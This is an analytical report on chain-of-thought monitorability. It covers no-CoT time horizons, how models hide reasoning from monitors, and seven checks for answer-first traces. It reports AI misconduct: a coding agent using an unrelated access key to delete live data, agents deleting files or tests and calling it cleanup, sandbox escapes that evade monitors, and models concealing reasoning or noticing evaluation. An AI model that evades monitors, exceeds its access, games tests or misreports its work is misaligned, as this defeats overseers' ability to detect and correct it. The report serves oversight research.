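Researchers measure this ability as a *no-CoT time horizon*. They find out how long people take to solve various problems, then test the model on the same problems without letting it write any reasoning. The horizon is the human solving time at which the model solves half the problems. A model with a 20-minute horizon may still answer almost immediately.

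*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* fits a curve to the results from a set of such tests:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(t / h)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and a is a negative number that sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the tests, so the tests were too easy to show where it starts to fail. The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers deal with this:

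| Model and method | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 minutes | 50 seconds to 62 minutes |
| Astra, tests as they stand | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Astra, without the tests it had mastered | 9.2 minutes | not given |
| Astra, with ten imaginary harder tests | 18.7 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

For the last estimate, the researchers assumed that Astra would score 0% on ten tests whose problems take people 2 to 96 hours. They think the true horizon is most likely 15 to 40 minutes. A reader objected that Astra might well solve some problems that take people more than two hours, and that its success does not follow a smooth curve anyway. This reader would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The objection is reasonable, and the researchers agree that they need tests with longer problems.

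The horizon is also a poor guide to reliability. With the imaginary tests included, the curve gives Astra an 80% chance of success only on problems that take people about a minute and a half. But the curve falls slowly, and by the formula Astra would still solve about a third of the problems that take people an hour.

Astra's raw scores are better evidence of progress because they don't depend on the curve. Without writing any reasoning, it solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. On graduate-level science questions it scored 89%, up from 64%, and on chess puzzles 78%, up from 34%. It still did badly on some puzzles that take many steps, scoring 31% on sudoku and 24% on crosswords.

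The researchers also added a meaningless sequence of numbers, counting up from 1, to the prompt. A sequence that ran to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens probably gave the model more places to do its calculations. Text that contains no reasoning for a monitor to read can therefore still help a model reach an answer.

This progress was faster than forecasters expected. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

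### Why better models need to write less

OpenAI's November 2026 study links no-CoT reasoning to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each actual next token)

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a written reasoning trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence that the two are strongly correlated and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

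If this relationship holds, developers can't easily avoid making the trace less necessary as they improve their models, because a language model's initial training consists largely of lowering its perplexity. The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity may also differ in size, data and design. A model that can work without a trace may still write one, which is one reason OpenAI calls no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

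Architecture can also let a model take more steps before it has to write something down. Draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through some of the same layers more than once. The loop sends results from later layers back to earlier ones without any text.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only traces did worse on Astra at most trace lengths, and so did a monitor that saw everything, but a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better.

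Most of the decline came from shorter traces. Astra more often wrote traces that were empty, nearly empty, or missing the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, much of the difference disappeared among the longer ones. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than its predecessor, it scored lower on almost every test.

In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but even its long traces gave what looked like independent reasons for them. If a patient says "I think this is shingles," Astra might therefore make a medical case for shingles without mentioning the patient's opinion in its trace.

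Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did. On this test, a monitor could learn something from the reply that was missing from the trace. Monitors usually search the trace for what the reply conceals.

When GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra cheated in similar ways on a coding test with impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code. OpenAI says Astra's wording is more ambiguous and fits an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not regard it as proof that Astra was hiding anything.

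### The dispute over Astra

Critics objected before the release. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) argued that a technique OpenAI was reportedly using, which made models reveal less of their thinking, might make monitoring difficult or impossible. He also pointed out that OpenAI had admitted better monitoring might have prevented the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

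OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its traces, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces during training. It found instead that this control rose along with no-CoT capability. This addresses only part of Marcus's concern, because OpenAI found in its November study that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. How much such changes contributed in Astra's case is unclear.

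OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares some of the critics' worries. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that developers are becoming less able to rely on reading traces. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. About a day later, according to The Stack, OpenAI announced that it would roll out Astra.

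OpenAI's main defence is that Astra behaves better. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flags depended partly on reading traces, though, some of the fall could be because the traces revealed less. OpenAI also says that its deployed monitors cover actions as well as traces, and that it has no current plans to let customers run Astra with reasoning switched off.

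OpenAI also concedes that if its next few generations of models show the same decline, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is studying alternatives, including reading models' activations, which Mirtaheri and Belkin found could match a trace-reading monitor in some tests. It is also studying training that encourages monitorability, as Anwar and colleagues have done with other models.

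Readers of the time-horizon estimate disagreed about how dangerous Astra's ability is. One reader argued that even four minutes of human-level planning is enough to consider escaping and look for first steps that seem harmless, and that a model on a long task can do this repeatedly. A second replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little time to plan an escape past good monitors, but worried that the trend could soon make oversight impossible.

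The main disagreement is over whether a model can join many short stretches of unwritten thought into a long plan. If Korbak and colleagues are right, such a plan must pass through written text at some points. But a model that can do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning needs fewer of these points, and the text at each one may reveal less of the plan.

### What the AI Security Institute found

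AISI tested Astra before its release and estimated its no-CoT horizon on mathematics problems at about 30 minutes, roughly ten times the earlier level. However, AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. By December, AISI's estimate was 40 minutes.

AISI also found Astra's traces harder to read than its predecessors' because they were more compressed and contained more unclear phrases, although AISI could generally follow the reasoning. AISI received summaries of the traces through OpenAI's interface, but up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. If customers had the same problem, they would have little reasoning to monitor, however informative the original traces were.

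These findings concern what Astra can do. AISI did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors. It also ran out of time to test Astra on long tasks with tools, and made no claim about how monitorable Astra was overall.

By December, AISI had looked for the same changes across several developers' models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. AISI and OpenAI both found that newer models are better at concealing their reasoning when told to.

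Models' awareness of testing makes all these results harder to interpret. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of attempts whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its trace. A model may write differently when it expects its trace to be read, so traces from a test may not represent those from ordinary use.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

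## When answering first is legitimate

Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they can prove it, and the guess doesn't count against the proof. Doctors do something similar when they recognize a disease and then write down the grounds for the diagnosis. Answering first is legitimate when a reader can reasonably rely on both the answer and its justification, even though the justification did not produce the answer. Only some model traces meet this standard.

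### Finding an answer and justifying it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a thinker finds a result from how they present it to others. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, terms that are still used. Real thinking is vague and often skips steps, so Reichenbach wanted philosophers to study a *rational reconstruction* of it, a tidied argument like the proof a mathematician publishes. Such an argument isn't flawed just because nobody actually thought that way.

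Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, quotes a modern version of the distinction between how someone came to accept a claim and whether the claim is justified. Someone can make a lucky guess that turns out to have a proof, or investigate carefully and still be mistaken.

Reichenbach himself asked for more than this. Aufrecht points out that a reconstruction in Reichenbach's sense has to keep any logical errors in the original thinking, so that critics can find them. Suppose a trainee diagnoses shingles because the last patient with the same job had it, and then writes a note about nerves and blisters. The note replaces a bad argument with a good one, so it isn't a reconstruction in this sense, though it may still justify the diagnosis.

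Some philosophers reject the distinction because they think the history of a claim can matter to whether people should believe it. That history doesn't matter for a proof, since a reader can check every step and needs nothing else. It can matter for a diagnosis, because the way physicians come to an idea can affect the evidence they later cite for it. In the heart-attack simulation, physicians who had heard about a blood clot ordered more tests for clots.

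Lawyers and military officers often state a conclusion first and then defend it. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters to do the same on yes-or-no questions about law, medicine and finance. The models were right 83.9% of the time when they answered first, 78.6% when they reasoned step by step, and 80.9% when they gave no explanation. When the researchers dropped the instructions to state the answer clearly and set it apart, answer-first accuracy fell to 51.0%. That drop is suspiciously large, and the scoring program may simply have had trouble finding the answers. The results show that answering first need not reduce accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it makes models reason better.

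### When a fast answer deserves trust

A justification rarely settles a medical question completely, so it also matters how good the author's first answers tend to be. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), came to this question from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and changed it if it seemed likely to fail. Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident judgments were wrong. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

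- The environment is regular enough that cues reliably go with outcomes.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

The expert does not have to be able to name the cues. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that newborns were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

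Confidence is not one of the conditions, because people also feel sure of bad intuitions, as the doctors who stayed confident on hard cases did. Long-term political forecasts don't meet the regularity condition, however experienced the forecaster is. Medicine is fairly regular, but a doctor may have had plenty of practice with one disease and none with another.

Doctors can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them. A single bad outcome can mislead doctors too. Caddick and colleagues describe doctors who had a patient bleed severely while taking warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes. For at least a year afterwards, these doctors were about 20% less likely to prescribe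 it to others with the same heart condition.

### Regularity and practice for a model

How reliably cues indicate the right answer depends mostly on the question, so a model faces much the same limits as a person. It may do somewhat better where the cues are weak, since Kahneman and Klein found that simple algorithms often beat experts there by applying the same rule every time. But a model can use only the cues it receives, and a written description of a rash includes only what someone noticed and recorded.

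A model gets its practice in training. In mathematics and programming, developers can score each attempt quickly and clearly. In diagnosis, the answer marked correct may be whatever a doctor recorded, so the model learns any mistake that nobody caught. Training can be as misleading as the typhoid ward. The coding model that Anwar and colleagues repaired had learned to cheat because its feedback rewarded the wrong skill.

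Developers already build models to answer without reasoning in writing. *Bongard* (2026) cites Kahneman and Klein in explaining how to train "machine intuition", and reports that one such model cut an online service's fees per correct result by about 70%. That saving is useful, but it does not show which questions the model gets wrong.

Kahneman and Klein offer their conditions as a way to judge an intuition when its accuracy is unknown, as a doctor's usually is. With a model, developers can measure accuracy directly by forcing immediate answers to thousands of questions and counting how many are right. Good training is also a reason to expect skill, but this count is stronger evidence.

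### Four conditions

A reader can reasonably rely on an answer-first justification when:

- The system has a measured record of accuracy on this kind of question when it answers at once.
- Someone can check the justification without trusting its author.
- The check could have changed the answer.
- The author does not present the justification as the route to the answer.

The track record that justifies answering first has to come from immediate answers, because a score achieved with a long reasoning trace measures a different process. The more harm a mistake could do, the better the record must be. A complete proof makes the author's record irrelevant, but most justifications leave some doubt, and readers can use the record to judge how much to worry about it.

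Without an independent check, a reader can only rely on what the author says. A laboratory can test blisters for the virus, and a pharmacist can redo a calculation, without trusting the model's account of its own thinking.

A check tests an answer only if it could have changed that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps of working, but analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4, so the working could not have led to a different answer. People can also settle on an answer without testing it. Told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many say at once that the ball costs 10 cents.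 Adding up the two prices would show the mistake, but Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at top universities never catch it.

Written reasons can change a model's answer. In a housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for reasons first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices, though the new choices were not necessarily better. Cox and colleagues write that when a confident model makes a slip in its written reasoning, it may be right to ignore the slip and keep its original answer. The condition for answering first should therefore be that real evidence against the answer would change it, even if some errors in the written reasoning would not.

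Presentation matters because many readers assume that a trace records how the model reached its answer, whereas mathematicians know that a published proof doesn't record how it was found. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces show how a model works. Among medical papers, where the researchers added further checks, 14 of 35 did so.

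This condition does not require a true account of how the answer was reached, which the author may be unable to give. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on a rough answer from memory, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits. A doctor who writes "Shingles, because the blisters follow one nerve" makes no claim about what came first, whereas one who writes "After weighing the alternatives, I conclude that this is shingles" claims that the weighing came before the answer. Even neutral wording can mislead if it appears above the answer in a box labelled "reasoning", so the developer who designs the display is partly responsible for meeting this condition.

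### A recognized rash

A typical case of shingles can meet all four conditions. Family doctors see the disease often, and its signs are regular. A colleague can look at the skin, read the patient's record and send a sample to a laboratory. Earlier outbreaks in the same place would make a good doctor reconsider. Other doctors know that a note gives the grounds for a diagnosis, not a record of the doctor's thoughts.

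A model can meet the same conditions if someone has measured how well it recognizes rashes without reasoning first, using photographs or descriptions like the ones it will receive. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explains it from textbook knowledge. Such an explanation helps a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it may also hide a systematic error. For example, a model that relies mainly on the patient's age could write excellent notes for older patients with shingles and still miss the disease in a 25-year-old. A good justification for one diagnosis therefore cannot replace measuring the model's accuracy over many patients.

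### A drug dose that takes several calculations

Suppose a patient weighs 72 kg and needs 5 mg of an invented drug per kilogram per day, in three equal doses. Poor kidney function halves the amount, and each millilitre of the solution contains 40 mg:

72 × 5 = 360 mg a day

360 / 2 = 180 mg a day

180 / 3 = 60 mg per dose

60 / 40 = 1.5 ml per dose

A model that settles on an answer before working through these steps is probably less justified than one that answers first when it recognizes a rash, because written reasoning tends to help most on problems with several steps. Only testing a particular model would show whether it can solve such problems without written reasoning.

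The dose is easy to check, but the check has to start from the patient's weight and test results. A model that has settled on 3 ml can write a derivation that leaves out the patient's kidney function, and every sum in it will be correct. A nurse who checks only the sums will approve double the right dose, a mistake that a pharmacist will find by working out the dose from the patient's data.

If the pharmacist also gets 1.5 ml, the dose is right however the model found it, but the pharmacist's calculation justifies the dose. Without that calculation or a very strong track record, the model should work out the dose before committing to an answer. It should also not present a guess as the result of a calculation.

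### Why an agent deleted a file

Suppose a coding agent deletes a test file and explains that it was a duplicate. An engineer compares the two copies and finds them identical, so the deletion did no harm. But the agent may have deleted the file because its program kept failing those tests. The engineer has confirmed a good reason to delete the file without learning whether it was the agent's reason. If it wasn't, the agent may delete another inconvenient file even if there is no copy.

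In the rash and dose cases, the reader wants to know about the patient, and a correct argument can settle the question no matter who wrote it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that when people ask a model why it gave an answer, they usually want reasons that make sense of the answer rather than a report on its activations. That is a fair account of a question about shingles. But when an agent has deleted a file, people want to know about the agent itself, and they need the cause of the deletion to predict what it will do next.

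This happened on a larger scale in April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. After a problem with its login details, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that also held the company's live data. This erased the backups too, but the hosting company later restored the data.

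When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying. The Tom's Guide article *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes a more specific version of the reply, in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The hosting company's logs could confirm which key and command the agent used, but not whether it had assumed the live data was safe. It may instead never have considered the live data, or may have recognized the risk and gone ahead. Clearer labels on the storage might prevent a wrong assumption, but they would do little to stop an agent that knowingly takes such risks.

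An apology is consistent with all of these possibilities. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a Replit agent had deleted another company's live database during a freeze on changes, and that it too admitted fault when questioned. Both agents may have described their mistakes correctly, or they may have supplied the most plausible cause afterward, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that when text is trained to accompany a process, people read it as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this.

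The four conditions can't make such an explanation acceptable, because anyone who explains an action is claiming to say what led to it. Developers also can't check the explanation against an agent's known motives, except in experiments where they plant the cause themselves. In Anthropic's experiments, where the planted cause was a hint, the models usually didn't mention it. A reader who wants to know why an agent acted needs a faithful account or evidence from outside the explanation.

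### Unusual cases

A good record on ordinary cases may not carry over to unusual ones. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and that experienced firefighters may never have faced a fire in a skyscraper with damaged supports. Overall accuracy can hide such gaps. A model that correctly diagnoses 99% of 900 ordinary rashes and 50% of 100 unusual ones is still right 94% of the time.

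Developers can measure accuracy separately for each kind of question, but they first have to decide which cases are unusual. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) sorted 40 policy questions by whether the right answer was intuitive, and checked the sorting against three people's answers. Their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.32), and what surprises one person may be obvious to another. In medicine, for example, family doctors often mistook the vaccinated German patients' rashes for shingles, and nothing may look unusual about such a case until someone asks about the vaccine.

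As this objection implies, a record alone is not enough. There should also be a check that could change the answer, because a laboratory test works as well on a strange rash as on a familiar one. If a case clearly falls outside the record and nobody can check the answer, the reader should not rely on the answer.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

A capable writer can make a good case for almost anything. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists as deceptive outputs arguments that sound valid but stress the supporting evidence and play down the rest. Qian and colleagues also warn that their conclusion-first format may make wrong answers more convincing.

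An author can mislead readers about a diagnosis by choosing which true facts to mention. Proofs largely avoid this problem, because no further fact can count against a valid proof from true premises. The reader of a diagnosis must check every sentence and also look for what the author left out, as the pharmacist did with the kidneys. If the reader lacks the knowledge or records to do that, the justification does not meet the condition that someone can check it. A more persuasive model makes it easier for readers to think they have met this condition, but the condition stays the same.

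### Responsibility

Unlike doctors, a model cannot lose a licence or be sued. The PocketOS agent, for example, faced no consequences when it confessed. This difference may affect accuracy as well as fairness. Kahneman and Klein suggest that experts who face direct consequences for their errors are less prone to overconfidence and more willing to say that a question is outside their field.

Being responsible for a diagnosis gives a doctor a reason to be careful and gives the patient someone to hold to account, but it does not make the diagnosis correct. A hospital or developer can accept liability for a model's answers, and a patient may reasonably insist that one of them does. Because a model faces no personal consequences for its mistakes, there is also good reason to demand a measured record of its accuracy, even though we often accept a licence from a doctor. Many doctors could not produce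 such a record, because they never learn what happened to their patients.

### Whether the standard is too strict for models

Barez and colleagues think it is fair to ask a model for a faithful account of how it reached its answer, even though people also give reasons that were not their real ones. They defend this stricter standard on three grounds. People often rely on a model's reasoning trace without testing it against documents and other evidence, as others can do with a professional's account. Training can teach a model to hide its aims, while people are not normally trained to separate what they say from what they think. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations, but it would be wrong to inspect people's thoughts at will.

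The best of these reasons is the danger that training teaches concealment, which has happened in experiments. The lack of outside tests is a reason to test the answer, and that doesn't require a faithful account of how the answer was reached. Access to activations makes the standard easier to meet, but it doesn't show that every answer needs to meet it.

The objection is largely right about answers. The nurses' warnings deserved attention before anyone could explain them, and so does a model's answer if the model has a good record and the answer can be checked. The standard for a model's actions is no stricter than the one people already face. An employee who deleted a company's database would have to explain why, and the company would check the explanation against the employee's messages and the computer logs before believing it.

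## How a monitor should treat an answer-first trace

A monitor usually doesn't know whether the model settled on its answer before writing the trace. The monitor can often find out, and can also run checks that don't rely on the trace being accurate. The table lists seven steps in order. Researchers have tested some of them on models, while others come mainly from medicine.

| Step | What it can detect | Main cost | Source of the evidence |
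|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have the model answer without a trace | Answers that did not need the trace | A few short extra runs | Models |
| 2. Read the trace as an argument | False premises and faulty logic | Time and access to the source material | Inferred from studies of models |
| 3. Judge the case before seeing the answer | Errors that a reader would otherwise accept | A second full assessment | Medicine, with partial tests on models |
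| 4. Ask what speaks against the answer | Premature closure and missing alternatives | Expert knowledge | Medicine |
| 5. Rerun without the cue or with the options reordered | Answers that depend on a hint or on position | Many extra runs | Models |
| 6. Add a probe | Early answers and hidden influences | Access to activations, and training data | Open models |
| 7. Check logs and effects | What an agent actually did | Record-keeping and investigation | Models and ordinary computer security |

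Few developers would have the resources to run all seven steps on every trace. They can run the steps that need few resources widely and reserve a second full assessment for answers and actions that could do serious harm.

### 1. Have the model answer without a trace

The monitor asks the model the same question several times and makes it answer immediately, as in forced answering. If these answers nearly always match the original, the model did not need its trace. If they vary or mostly differ from the original, the model probably did some of its reasoning in the trace, so the trace is better evidence of how it reached the answer. The monitor should compare individual answers instead of overall scores.

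These runs take little compute, but a customer may not be able to turn off a model's reasoning. A long agent task also has no single answer to force, so the monitor can instead copy the record up to one decision, such as whether to delete a file, and make the model choose immediately.

A matching answer shows that the model could have reached its answer without the trace, but not that it ignored the trace in this case. Newer models can do more without a trace, so developers need to repeat the test for each new model.

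### 2. Read the trace as an argument

If the model did not need its trace to reach the answer, the monitor should treat the trace like the doctor's note on the rash, as an argument for the answer rather than a record of how the model found it. The monitor should check each premise against the patient's record, then check whether the conclusion follows. For a drug dose, it should calculate the dose from the patient's weight and test results rather than rely on the sums in the trace.

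These checks take time and require access to whatever the model saw. They can also miss relevant facts that the trace leaves out.

The monitor should still investigate any sign of misconduct in the trace, whether or not the model needed the trace. The absence of such a sign is much weaker evidence, because even a trace the model needed can leave out a hint. This may be harder in a long trace. In AISI's tests, even recent models told to leave out specified content struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

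### 3. Judge the case before seeing the answer

Researchers have tested this step on a large scale in breast cancer screening. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, and at some centres the software hides the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using data on 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screen, the second reader agreed an estimated 69.8% of the time if the decision was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

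In England, blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision seems to have reduced false alarms without catching more cancers. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not, while screening caught about 82% of cancers either way. However, the centres were not randomly assigned to the two arrangements. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

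Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch programme in which blinded reading caught 83% of cancers and unblinded reading 76%. That programme recalled every woman the two readers disagreed about, while the English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group.

A second reader also creates work. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, single reading of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. A blinded second reader recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer.

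A monitor using this method works from the original material and commits to an answer before looking at the model's answer and trace. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested a weaker version. They asked models to judge whether agents had completed tasks such as adding the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The judges tended to approve flawed attempts and write reasons for doing so. The researchers then had the judges describe what a good attempt would look like before seeing the agent's work, which improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points. The judges still saw the attempt before giving a verdict, so they were not fully blinded.

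Showing a judge model an earlier verdict can lead it to reverse a correct one. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite verdict. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, yet the note led them to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still failed the agent. In at least two-thirds of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

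Developers should therefore hide earlier verdicts from the judge, and probably also the agent's own claim that it succeeded. When Brown and colleagues placed the note among the agent's messages, it still had about half the effect.

The main drawback is having to solve the problem twice. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a theoretical physics system with a similar check built in. Separate reviewer models rederive results with their own tools, and the system withholds the final answer until a reviewer approves it. But the reviewers see the result they are checking, so the check is independent but not blind. A blind judge is also of little use if it cannot solve the problem, and its agreement can mislead if it makes the same mistakes as the model.

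### 4. Ask what speaks against the answer

A monitor that has worked through the case can compare its own list of possible answers with the trace. It should identify findings that count against the model's answer, and plausible alternatives that the trace omits or rejects without a reason. For the rash, it would look for earlier outbreaks in the same place and check whether the trace includes serious consideration of herpes simplex.

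This step comes from structured reflection, which helped residents with complex cases but did not help medical students. A monitor probably also needs to know the subject for the step to work. By asking the questions, the monitor may find that the model never requested a laboratory test, but it can't learn what the test would have shown.

A monitor that looks for faults may also report ones that aren't there. Brown and colleagues gave a judge a list of error types and asked which ones an agent had made. The judge reported many more errors when a note said they were present than when the note only asked it to check. In a separate test, on four of five sets of tasks, false notes turned a correct pass into a fail more often than they turned a correct fail into a pass. Asking the monitor "Is there evidence against shingles?" is therefore safer than telling it that the model overlooked such evidence.

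### 5. Rerun without the cue or with the options reordered

To test whether a user's suggestion, such as "I think this is shingles", influenced the answer, the monitor can run the model with and without that sentence. It should compare many runs of each, because answers vary by chance. This can reveal an influence that doesn't appear in the trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models changed their answers most often when the hint was an earlier answer attributed to the model, and least often when it was a label in the formatting, so earlier answers are a sensible cue to remove first.

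When a model chooses between options, the monitor can test whether their order affects the choice by changing it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping the order of two responses changed 12% to 32% of judge models' verdicts. Stronger judges changed fewer verdicts, but every judge changed some. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found a large position bias in a weak model and only a small one in capable models. A monitor that is itself a model needs the same test.

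The monitor can also remove a piece of evidence, such as the burning pain, to see whether the answer depends on it. But the answer may change because of the edit itself rather than the missing evidence. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* addressed this by also running pictures through the editing software without removing anything, and found that removing an object had a larger effect. With text, the monitor could delete an irrelevant sentence for comparison. An unchanged answer does little to show that the model ignored the burning pain if other clues point to the same disease.

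Someone has to recognize the cue before the monitor can remove it. Some cues, such as a specialist's opinion, are also good evidence, so a model that changes its answer without them may be behaving reasonably. With agents, the monitor needs a safe copy of the environment, because it can't rerun an action like deleting a live database.

### 6. Add a probe where activations are available

A probe may detect an early answer or the influence of a hint that the trace leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin needed thousands of questions to train their probe, each asked without a hint and then with a hint towards each option in turn. A trained probe takes little compute to run and can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

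The attention probe worked much better than the other type on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Boppana and colleagues trained it on general examination questions and found that it also worked on graduate-level science questions, and that extra training on those questions barely improved it. Developers may therefore not need a new probe for every subject, although both sets used four-option questions.

Probes can pick up information that the model isn't using, so a monitor should follow up a probe's alarm with a blind assessment or a rerun instead of treating it as conclusive. Customers of closed models usually can't use probes, because they have no access to the activations.

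### 7. For actions, check logs and effects

Suppose an agent deletes a file and says it was a duplicate. That explanation is only part of the evidence. The monitor can check the logs to see whether the agent opened both copies before deleting one. If it never looked at the second copy and nobody told it about that copy, it probably had no basis for its explanation when it acted. The monitor should also check the effects, such as whether the remaining copy is intact and whether the program now passes tests it used to fail.

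Ordinary security systems can help. AISI describes a model that faced an impossible hacking test and tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt triggered a security alert that did not depend on what the model said about its aims. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes model monitors as working alongside such security and network monitoring.

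Checking logs is not enough either. AISI also tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain them, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

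Detailed logs take effort to keep and review, and reading them after the event cannot prevent the harm. If an action can't be undone, the monitor has to check the command before the agent runs it. Logs also don't always show the agent's motive, but a trace may. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring traces in addition to using other safety methods.

### What a coherent trace is worth

A monitor can learn more from blind assessment than from a well-written trace, as an example with invented numbers helps show. Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 rashes and gets 900 right, so before any checks a given answer has a 90% chance of being right. The model writes a coherent trace for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives 855 right answers and 80 wrong ones with coherent traces. About 91% of these 935 answers are right, so a coherent trace raises the chance by only about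 one percentage point.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one possibility over another. Here, it is the chance of seeing the evidence if the answer is right divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong:

likelihood ratio of a coherent trace = 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19

A ratio of 1 would mean that the evidence makes no difference. To apply the ratio, the monitor multiplies it by the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

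odds before reading the trace = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

odds after reading the trace = 9 × 1.19 = 10.7, or about 91%

Now suppose a second judge diagnoses each rash without seeing the model's answer or trace. It agrees with 90% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones:

likelihood ratio of agreement = 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

odds after agreement = 10.7 × 4.5 = 48, or about 98%

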